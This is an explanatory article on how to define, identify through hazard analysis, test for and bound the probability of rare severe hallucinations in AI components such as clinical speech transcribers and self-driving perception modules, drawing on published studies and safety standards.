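# Rare severe hallucinations in AI components: finding them by testing and bounding their probability

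## What a severe hallucination is, and what it means to bound one

An AI component is a learned part of a larger system, and people or other parts of the system use its outputs. Examples are the speech transcriber in a clinic, the program that turns the transcript into a medical note, and the perception module that identifies what is on the road ahead of a self-driving car. All of them sometimes produce a wrong output that looks just like a right one, which is usually called a hallucination. Most hallucinations do little damage, but a few could injure or kill someone, and in a good component those few may be so rare that a long series of tests never finds one. Anyone who wants to deploy the component would still like to know their probability, or at least an upper bound on it.

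### False by which standard

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means vivid perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts this history and cites a survey across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. For language, the disagreement is mostly about what an output has to agree with. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses two common terms for this. A faithfulness hallucination is an output inconsistent with the source the model received, whether or not the output is true. A factuality hallucination makes a false claim about the world, whatever the source contains. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model's output gives 1998, which is a faithfulness hallucination even though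 the date is correct.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the two meanings. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to statements that the source does not support, even true ones, and with general-purpose language models it came to cover any fluent falsehood. Liu and colleagues propose that every use assumes a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which reference takes priority when two conflict. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher would probably count that as a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering would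 not. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate has therefore chosen a reference and a priority rule, perhaps without realising it.

In perception, output is judged against the physical scene, and here too usage of "hallucination" differs. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) reserves the word for objects that are not there. Its detectors were given pictures of bicycles with missing parts and reported those parts where they would normally be. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for phantom vehicles, missed vehicles, misplaced vehicles and information that arrives late. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists what a tester has to settle before counting misses, including how to treat hidden objects, which areas matter for safety and how closely a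 detection must match the real object.

A hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover all these cases, is an output that presents something as true or real when it is false or absent from the source or scene. A missed pedestrian fits, because a list of objects that leaves out the pedestrian presents the crossing as empty. Omissions from a medical note fit less well, because leaving something out is not a claim, and medical studies tend to count them separately. They can still mislead a reader, so they matter below as confident errors even where they are not strictly hallucinations.

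### What makes an error confident

A confident error is a wrong output with no usable sign of doubt, so whoever receives it is likely to act on it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the word hallucination to such errors. They treat an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and they argue that a confident wrong answer is more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include wrong answers that expressed uncertainty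 as well as confident errors.

Confidence here is a property of the output. The model's internal numbers may contain some trace of uncertainty, but it protects nobody unless it reaches the person or program that acts. The sign of uncertainty must also be usable. A standing notice that AI notes may contain mistakes appears on right and wrong notes alike, so it does not help a doctor pick out the wrong one. Perception modules usually attach a score to each detected object, and the planning software ignores objects below some threshold. A phantom car with a high score is therefore a confident error, while one with a low score is ignored. A missed car has no score. Nascimento and colleagues draw an analogy with human hallucination, saying that the control software may treat a false perception "with the same force and clarity" as a genuine one.

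A warning is useful because it lets the receiver do something else, such as replay the recording, slow the car down or call a colleague. Without one, the remaining protection is to check everything, which is hard to keep up when nearly everything is correct. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, argues that high accuracy can raise the risk that an error is missed, because people tend to accept what a usually reliable machine gives them. The paper offers this as background and did not measure it. Its trial with 101 physicians found a different problem, which was that physicians left out good recommendations the AI had given them. How much people rely on a confident output probably varies a good deal with the setting, and when the receiver is another program, there may be no checking at all.

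### How often and how badly

An error rate counts errors but doesn't measure the harm they cause. That requires a harm scale, and medicine has a widely used one from the World Health Organization, with the classes none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a version in which "severe" covers outcomes that require a life-saving or other major intervention, shorten life expectancy or cause major lasting harm. A severe error is a confident error that could plausibly cause harm in the top classes of a stated scale. The harm only has to be plausible because most errors never lead to it, for example because somebody notices the error or the patient would not have taken the drug anyway.

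In speech transcription, a plain count of errors can be badly misleading. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient's "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding", a one-word error that reverses the clinical meaning. When they had clinicians judge the impact of errors in nearly 300 patient utterances, word error rate and the other standard text measures tracked those judgements only weakly.

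Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured both the frequency and the severity of errors in AI-written notes of primary-care consultations. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences and found 191 hallucinations (1.47%). They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This is a lower threshold than "severe" on the WHO scale. The notes also omitted 1,712 sentences, but the doctors rated only 16.7% of these omissions as major. Counting only major errors therefore reduces the ratio of omissions to hallucinations from about nine to one to just over three to one.

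A component with a higher error rate can therefore be the safer one. Suppose transcriber A makes an error in 1% of recordings and one in ten thousand of its errors is severe, while transcriber B makes an error in only 0.1% of recordings but one in a hundred of its errors is severe. A produces a severe error once in a million recordings and B once in a hundred thousand, so B is ten times more dangerous even though its overall error rate, the usual measure, is ten times lower.

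The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that real models differ in this way. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available language models and scored every answer for severity from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. But by Wang's fitted slopes, each further point of severity in the upper part of the scale cut the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B. The result deserves some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint, several of its pre-registered checks failed (merging the nine severity levels into five scrambled the ranking of models), and the scale measures how misleading an answer is, which is only loosely related to injury.

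Averages hide rare severe errors for the same reason. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested the now old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a few of them could still have been terrible. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 notes drafted from recorded consultations, in which 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Severe errors at these rates are not rare, and a few hundred cases are enough to measure them. Measurement becomes difficult when a component is good enough that a test of ordinary size shows no severe errors.

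### What the probability is a probability of

Reliability engineers count failures per demand. A demand is one request for an output, such as a recording to transcribe or a note to write. The failure probability here is the chance that a demand drawn from real use produces a severe error. This probability depends heavily on the unit chosen. Asgari and colleagues found 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes, or one for every 155 sentences. If no note contained more than one, nearly one note in five had a major hallucination.

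For a car's perception module, the natural unit is less obvious, but a whole encounter with an obstacle makes a better demand than a single frame. In the scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the tracking software drops that vehicle after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A single missed frame is harmless, so the per-frame failure rate is a poor measure of crash risk. Multiplying that rate by itself would be worse, because it assumes that frames are independent. With a 1% miss rate, nine misses in a row would then practically never happen. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next.

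An input "drawn from real use" is one drawn from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the component meets in real use. The profile includes how many recordings are noisy, how many patients have a strong accent, and how many questions concern children. The same component has different failure probabilities under different profiles. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), a panel of language models flagged as critical 13.4% of one model's answers to clinical case questions and 2.9% of its answers to questions about biomedical research. The model's failure probability in a hospital could differ from both figures, because it depends on what the hospital's staff would ask.

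The same input can also give different outputs, because language models usually pick each word at random from a distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for the birthday of one of them, with the instruction to give it only if known, and got three different dates, all wrong. The failure probability accounts for chance in both the input and the output. It is the sum, over all possible inputs, of the chance that the input arrives times the chance that the output then fails. Some researchers call the second chance the elicitation probability.

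A component that always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest has the same failure probability as one that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any input. Repeating the same test input can eventually expose the second component, but only new inputs help with the first. Users of the first component will also get the same wrong answer if they repeat a request that failed. Real language models lie between these two cases. Kim and colleagues report that, across settings for the random choice of words, Llama models repeated their exact text only 34% of the time, while the classification of their answers (correct, uncertain or one of two types of hallucination) agreed 85% of the time. For an object detector that always gives the same output for the same image, the only randomness is in which image arrives.

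### Estimates, bounds and forecasts

Testers can make three kinds of claim about a failure probability, and readers often confuse them. An estimate is a single best guess, typically the share of tests that failed. An upper bound is a value that the failure probability does not exceed, stated with a confidence level and its assumptions. A forecast is a claim about what will happen over some period of future use.

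Suppose a team runs a thousand tests on inputs drawn at random from the operational profile and sees no failure. The estimated failure probability is zero, but the true probability could be higher. A formula for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If many teams tested their components this way, and the assumptions held every time, at most about one team in twenty would report a bound below its component's true failure probability.

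This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that this particular component fails less than 0.3% of the time, which would also depend on how good the component was likely to be before the tests. The 0.3% is an upper bound rather than the expected failure rate, and the true rate may be a thousand times smaller. The bound holds only for the version of the component that the team tested, for inputs like those the team drew, and for errors that its grader (the person, program or model that judges the outputs) could recognise. If the vendor updates the model or a new group of patients arrives, the old bound no longer applies without further argument.

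Forecasts are riskier, because they usually reach beyond the conditions of the test. Wang fitted a severity curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The predictions ranked the models in roughly the right order, though the correlation was modest. They were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and were not too high by that much for any model. Underestimates like these would make a component look safer than it is.

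### One in a million, ten million times a day

A failure probability of one in a million per recording may be negligible for a single user, but a transcription service that handles ten million recordings a day would produce about ten failures a day at that rate, or some 3,650 a year. If each failure is an error like a reversed statement about bleeding or a tenfold drug dose, a serious number of patients could be affected.

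Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. A random sample of 10,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of containing one such failure, and it takes a million on average to see the first. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check their 12,999 sentences, to their knowledge the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes. A million judgements would be 77 times as many, and would cover only one version of one product. Wu and colleagues conclude that expert review of sampled cases cannot systematically detect rare severe failures. Views differ on whether a feasible number of tests can still put an upper limit on the probability of failures that the tests may never show.

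## How confident errors are identified as safety hazards

Before engineers can test a component for severe errors, they must decide which errors would be severe, which depends on what people use the component for. They do this through hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system in which an accident can happen but need not. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, which is a hazard even when nobody is in its way.

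Engineers can work forward from each way the component's output could be wrong to its possible consequences, or backward from a hazard to its possible causes. They usually combine forward and backward analysis, but according to the chapter, no technique guarantees a complete list.

### One transcriber, step by step

In one hypothetical case, a program transcribes consultations in a doctor's surgery. A second program turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. Researchers have recorded real errors of this kind.

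The analysis begins with the component's function. Here it must transcribe what the doctor and patient say and, as is easy to forget, write nothing when nobody is speaking. The description must also say where the component begins and ends. Many products place a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether a sound is speech, in front of the transcriber, and some discard whatever the detector classifies as silence. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup with Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model. When a detector called Silero discarded audio, the word error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because of missing words. If a patient lowers her voice to mention something embarrassing, her words might never reach the transcript, and a test of the transcriber alone wouldn't show the problem.

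Engineers next identify the ways the output can be wrong. They often work through a fixed list of prompts (nothing, too much, something else, the reverse, too late) so that they don't stop at the errors they already know about. For the surgery, "nothing" gives the lost whisper, "something else" gives a similar but wrong drug name, and "the reverse" gives a symptom recorded as denied when the patient reported it. People think of some errors only after seeing them. When Mansoor and colleagues played recordings in two languages to a Whisper set-up with only English selected, it translated the other language into English in 18% of the recordings. A doctor reading such a transcript would see no gap and might mistake the machine translation for the patient's own words.

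The example followed here is a "too much" error. While the doctor listens to the patient's chest and nobody speaks, the transcriber writes "I take apixaban every day." This patient has never taken apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots).

The note-writing program acts on the sentence first, filing the drug under current medication. The doctor then skims a tidy note and signs it. Months later, a hospital doctor who has never met the patient reads the record. Each reader is less likely to notice the error than the one before, because the summary removes the odd context and the recording may no longer exist.

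The hazard is a record that lists an anticoagulant the patient does not take. The error could remain there for years without consequence. But if she has a stroke, the hospital may withhold clot-dissolving treatment, which is riskier for people on anticoagulants, and she could die or be left disabled.

Existing checks reduce the chance of this. The doctor may spot the drug, the prescription history will not contain it, and the patient or her family may correct it if anyone asks. A clinic might also add an automatic checker, but these are far from reliable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), GPT-4o mini caught 62.6% of a transcriber's hallucinations and Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 35.7%. Both models were given the correct transcript to compare against, which a checker in a clinic would not have.

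The next step is to assign a severity class. Since the patient could die, this error belongs in the top classes of the harm scale. The last step is to set the tolerable rate. Suppose the clinic's managers accept one serious injury from this hazard per ten million consultations, the doctor catches 90% of false drug entries, and one in twenty of the rest injures someone. Then one in 200 false entries leads to injury, so the transcriber may produce at most one false entry per 50,000 consultations. If the doctor catches only half of them, the limit tightens to one per 250,000. These figures are invented, but in practice the share of errors that people catch is also usually a guess, and the component's target depends on it.

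Working backward from the false entry to its possible causes tightens the limit further. The same entry could come from the note-writing program, another patient's recording or a doctor's slip of the tongue, so only part of the allowance can go to the transcriber.

### The Whisper study of 2023

Invented speech became a well-known hazard largely through *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). In spring 2023, the researchers sent OpenAI's Whisper service 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find invented text, they ran each recording twice, picked out transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, and checked those by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed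 any invention that came out the same both times.

Invented text was harder to spot because much of the transcript around it was accurate. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly but added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The 187 recordings yielded 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. They sorted the harms into violence (19%), false associations, such as made-up names or illnesses (13%), and false authority, such as thanking viewers or giving a web address (8%), with some overlap.

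The 38% includes errors that could harm reputations or distress readers as well as dangerous ones, and the researchers had no particular use in mind, so it is not the share of errors that are severe in the sense used here. Severity depends on the use, so the same list of errors has to be rated again for each one. In a medical note, "Thank you for watching" is absurd and most doctors would delete it, but an invented illness is more plausible and therefore more dangerous. An invented threat might matter most in a transcript of a prison phone call.

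Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were a cause, since they give the model background noise but no speech to transcribe. Speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of the recording on average, against 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their recordings, against 1.2% for the control group. A regression also linked invented text to a larger share of silence and to more words spoken. Within each group, though, the share of silence differed little between recordings with and without invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, it was 42.4% with invented text and 40.6% without. Pauses seem to raise the risk, but they would not help predict which recording will fail.

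In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 recordings again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Some errors would have disappeared anyway, since they vary from run to run. But chance cannot explain most of the drop, because by the study's counts, a recording that failed in one of the spring runs also failed in the other about 80% of the time.

The researchers also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This test was weak because the recordings had been chosen for Whisper's failures on them, and another company's transcriber would probably fail on different ones.

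### Transcribers since then

Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that invent speech. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of real speech for which people marked hallucinations in the transcripts, reports them in all seven modern transcribers it covers. The invented text was similar across models and drew heavily on a small set of phrases.

How often transcribers hallucinate depends heavily on the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested several newer transcribers on standard speech collections and found hallucinations in about 0.01% of English samples. For most of them, the rate rose to between 0.3% and 1.8% when speakers mixed languages. On recordings of noise alone, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found invented text in 25.2% of files for Qwen3-ASR, a recent Chinese model. In the first paper, a model from the same family hallucinated on 0.014%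 of the English samples. The two papers may count hallucinations somewhat differently, but that is very unlikely to explain a 1,800-fold difference.

Whisper itself still often produces text when there is no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the large-v3 version on 42 clips of faint empty-room background sound, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. On music, it did so 97% of the time. An earlier study by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Mansoor and colleagues used only ten silent clips, but their results show how much the surrounding software matters. One of OpenAI's hosted versions of Whisper produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", while OpenAI's streaming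 version produced none.

Zolkepli also searched existing audio collections for clips that made a transcriber fail, counting a clip if the output looped or contained words where Silero detected no speech. The share of such clips ranged from 54.7% in a collection of noisy YouTube clips to 0.01% in carefully prepared read speech. Some of the apparent inventions may be real words, because Silero misses a lot of whispering. Still, the share was only 0.41% in podcasts and videos already cut down to the spoken parts. Test collections are often cut this way, unlike recordings from a doctor's surgery, where people stop talking to undress or have their blood pressure taken.

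Speech impairments still cause hallucinations. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on speakers whose condition makes their speech hard to understand. It counted a transcript as hallucinated if it had more errors than the number of words spoken. Voxtral-Small had the lowest hallucination rate, at 2.6%, but this rose to 8.3% when the researchers added clinical information to its instructions. Some of these hallucinated transcripts repeated the speech difficulties described in the patient's profile.

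Suppressing invented text can create another hazard, the loss of real speech. The Silero filter that lost so much whispered speech also removed all text from the silent clips. The TEN detector kept the word error rate on whispered speech at 10.7%, close to the rate without any filter, but let through text on two of the ten silent clips. Retraining the model carries the same risk. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech. It produced words for only 16.7% of the room recordings, but it also recovered only 41.1% of the phrases Whisper tends to invent when the audio actually contained them, compared with 69.8% for standard large-v3. He then trained versions on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing such phrases. The best version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still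 produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

Zolkepli and Mansoor's team both work for companies with an interest in speech software, and other researchers have had little time to check either set of results. None of these rates separates harmful inventions from harmless ones. There is good evidence that newer transcribers still invent speech, but hardly any on how often they invent something that could injure a patient.

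### The same error at different moments

For a self-driving car, simulation can show whether an error leads to harm. Nascimento and colleagues inserted false perceptions into the data that a simulated car's perception module sends to its control software, and counted the collisions. They didn't need to know why a perception module would make such errors.

The car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five other cars had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. Its control software estimated when each would reach the junction and steered for a gap. The researchers ran 18,356 crossings, 8,695 as a baseline and 9,661 with one of six types of false perception switched on. Across all six types, false perception multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Odds are the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none, so with a baseline chance of about 1%, this is close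 to a tripling of the collision rate.

| What the control software received | Collision odds relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A real car missing (missed detection) | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Every car in one part of the view missing (blind region) | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Cars rotated from their true direction (angular drift) | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| A car that was not there (phantom) | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
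| Information arriving late (latency) | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Cars nearer or further than they were (linear drift) | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

Results within a type of error varied widely around these averages. The odds of a collision were 6.09 times baseline when the missing or phantom car was the first of the five, 5.00 times when it was the second, and 0.24 times when it was the third. In that last case there were fewer collisions than with no injected error. A 25-degree rotation to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left made no clear difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

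An error becomes dangerous when it changes what the receiver does at a moment when that change leads to harm. If the first car is missing from the control software's input, the software may choose a gap that isn't there. Missing a car that will pass after the vehicle has crossed changes nothing. A false perception can even help by accident, such as when a phantom makes the vehicle wait for a wider gap. Nascimento and colleagues did not establish which of these happened with the third car. They attribute the result to the layout and expect other starting speeds or positions would change it.

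The figure of 0.24 is also less certain than it looks. Judging by the reported standard error, it comes from about three collisions in roughly a thousand runs, where the baseline rate would have given about thirteen. Because the study compared 17 settings with the baseline, one of them could look this protective by luck. The contrast between the first car and the third is much too large to be luck, and it is enough to show that "missed detection" is too coarse a label for a hazard.

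The odds in the table probably understate the effect of an error that actually occurs. In half of the error settings, a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether the error would occur, with a chance between 1% and 50%. All of these runs counted as runs with errors, although on average only about 18% of them contained one. Collisions did not differ clearly from the baseline at chances of 1% and 5%, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.53 times higher. This pattern would be expected if the errors caused the collisions.

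The study's second measure, the smallest distance to another car, is hard to interpret. In the runs with a single draw, it averaged 1.73 metres less than the baseline of 8.62 metres. Errors in 18% of runs could not alone explain that drop, because even a distance of zero in all of those runs would have lowered the average by less than 1.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

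Results from a single simulated junction cannot establish how dangerous a perception error is in general. The traffic came only from the left, which probably explains why rotations to the right did so much more damage. The control software was deliberately simple, and a better one might keep tracking a car that briefly disappears. The researchers also chose how often the errors occurred, so the results give no crash rate for any real car. An experiment like this can fill in one step of the analysis, from error to harm, for one situation. A manufacturer would need to repeat it for other situations, such as motorways, pedestrian crossings and rain, and then multiply each result by how often the car meets that situation.

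### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards for road vehicles already account for this dependence on context. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, grades each hazardous event by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and whether the driver or others could still avoid them. Confident errors don't fit this standard well, because a perception module can miss a pedestrian when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers following it search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including unknown ones, and set their own criteria for an acceptable remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI components in road vehicles.

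IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for industrial systems, and neural networks do not fit it. Ladkin (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that nobody he knew who was working on the standard's next edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. Many of those people were drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use such networks in critical systems by surrounding them with other safeguards. Ladkin was reporting his colleagues' views, but he knows the committee's work closely.

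Clinical software in England falls under DCB0129, an NHS standard that requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log. The steps above for the false apixaban entry would fill one row of that log. A companion standard, DCB0160, puts similar duties on the hospital or surgery that installs the product. The usual risk matrix combines five grades of severity with five of likelihood, all described in words, so a manufacturer can complete the log without measuring a failure rate. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, runs a scheme called the AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers on what safety evidence AI devices should need.

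IEC 61508 and civil aviation guidance do give numbers. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Guidance from the American and European aviation regulators sets a limit for each failure condition in a large aeroplane according to its consequences. In the table, 10⁻⁵ means one in a hundred thousand and 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

| Class | Dangerous failures per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
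|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Aviation, major | none | about 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour |
| Aviation, hazardous | none | about 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour |
| Aviation, catastrophic | none | about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour |

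The per-demand and hourly figures are easy to mix up. The per-demand figures, which look more lenient, are for functions like an emergency shutdown that a plant may need once in several years. A transcriber in a busy surgery works all day, so the hourly figures apply. At four consultations an hour, one false drug entry in 50,000 consultations comes to 8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is eight times the maximum for SIL 1, the least strict level.

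The comparison is a little unfair to the transcriber because the limits apply to a complete safety function with all its checks, and a system with good independent checks can tolerate a worse component. Neither scheme requires anyone to prove such a rate for software by testing alone. Both rely mainly on a strict development process, and Ladkin counts more than fifty documentation requirements in IEC 61508. There is much less evidence of this kind for a learned component, which is largely why people turn to test results instead.

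### Components without a fixed function

Hazard identification starts from a statement of what the component is for, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The people who train a language model or a transcriber cannot know whether it will be used to write party invitations or discharge letters. *Safety* accepts much of this objection, saying that machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification and that sometimes nobody can say what a correct output would be. Without that information, the forward analysis seems to have no starting point.

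The usual reply is that hazards should be analysed separately for each use. According to the chapter, software can be unsafe only through what it controls or whom it informs. Whisper has no function until it is put to use, for example in a surgery, and the hazard of a false drug entry comes from that setting. Measurements support this view, because even Whisper's reliability depends partly on how it is installed. Across nine ways of running it, Mansoor and colleagues found word error rates on whispered speech from 7.7% to 80.7%.

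This argument is convincing where the use is narrow and stays narrow. But it requires every organisation that builds on the model to do its own analysis, and to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model, as OpenAI did between two of Koenecke and colleagues' runs. Many will lack the staff to do this. Uses also change, for instance when a surgery buys a transcriber for dictating letters and then leaves it running during consultations.

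The reply is weakest for an assistant that doctors can ask anything. "Answers questions from clinicians" hardly counts as a function, and no list of its possible wrong answers will be close to complete. The organisation can narrow the use until it is possible to analyse, for example by allowing only questions about drug doses. Otherwise it has to accept that the list will miss some hazards.

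## How test suites are designed to find confident errors

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they need a test suite, which is a set of inputs and a way of judging the outputs. Before writing any items, testers must decide whether the suite will sample real use or hunt for failures. If they draw inputs at random from the operational profile, the share that fail estimates the failure probability. Hunting, which means choosing inputs they expect to cause trouble, finds failures much faster, and a single severe error proves that the component can make one. But the share of hunted items that fail depends mainly on how the testers chose them, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate outside the suite.

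Most published suites search for errors, including some that start out as samples. FACTS Parametric, a set of factual questions from Google, began with questions that reflect the interests of many users, but its makers then kept only those that were difficult for models (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). Such filtering changes scores even when the models stay the same. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up an older question set and, near the end, dropped 73 of the remaining 1,073 questions because leading models had all answered them correctly. This step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. The drop was small because earlier steps had already favoured hard questions, and a stricter filter could have made it almost any size.

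### Kinds of test item

The simplest items ask for rare facts. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints a question from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, about when the philosopher Paul Redding first used the expression "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions are to give only the answer or to state clearly that the model doesn't know. A good item of this kind has a single, stable answer supported by evidence. *HalluLens* (2025) lists these properties among the criteria for one well-known question set.

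Other questions have no answer that the component could know, so it should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, an older set of factual questions, given without supporting text. Any answer counted as a hallucination. A component that always declined would score 100% on such a test, so testers also need answerable questions to detect excessive caution. In a second test of 50 items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced no hallucinations when instructed to abstain without evidence, but each declined 10% of answerable questions. For a program that writes medical notes, the equivalent item is a consultation in which the patient names a drug but never gives the dose, and the program should leave the dose blank.

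A false-premise item assumes something untrue. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. Similarly, a doctor might ask an assistant why a patient stopped taking apixaban when the patient had never taken it. Declining to give a reason is not enough, because if the assistant replies that the record gives none, the doctor will still believe that the patient once took the drug.

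Testers look for each of a summary's claims in the source, and then look for the source's important facts in the summary. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a 60-question test on long medical records. An answer passes only if at least two of three judge models find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. If the record doesn't mention anticoagulants, an invented apixaban prescription might pass because it doesn't contradict anything. The company's test of legal work is stricter, because any material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero.

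Silence and noise are convenient test inputs for a transcriber because the correct output is always no text. Zolkepli's recordings of an empty room are an example. For the surgery, clips recorded there would be better, such as half a minute in which the doctor listens to a patient's chest.

For many medical questions, testers have no single right answer to compare the output with. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Adding background noise to a recording should not change the drugs listed in the note, while changing "some bleeding" to "no bleeding" should reverse the finding. If two outputs that should agree do not, at least one of them is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

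Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used this idea on a large scale. They combined 37 mental-health disorders, 518 invented patients and 48 writing styles into 3.2 million prompts, and collected about 29,000 answers from three models. Gender, race and writing style should mostly not affect whether the model recommends seeing a doctor. Style made the largest difference, but the size and even the direction of its effect depended on the grader. On one model's answers, one grader found more recommendations to see a doctor when questions had little detail than when they were detailed, and another grader found the opposite. The team had also removed answers that were too similar to one another, so the remaining answers were selected for their differences and are not a representative sample.

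### Repeats and searches

Because a language model's output varies, testers often run the same input several times. If an input has a 5% chance of triggering a failure on each run, a single run will probably miss it, ten runs have a 40% chance of showing it, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. The runs must use the same settings as the product, since the setting that controls randomness in word choice affects how much the outputs vary. Repeated runs don't add new patients to the test, so running a hundred patients' recordings ten times each still covers only those hundred patients.

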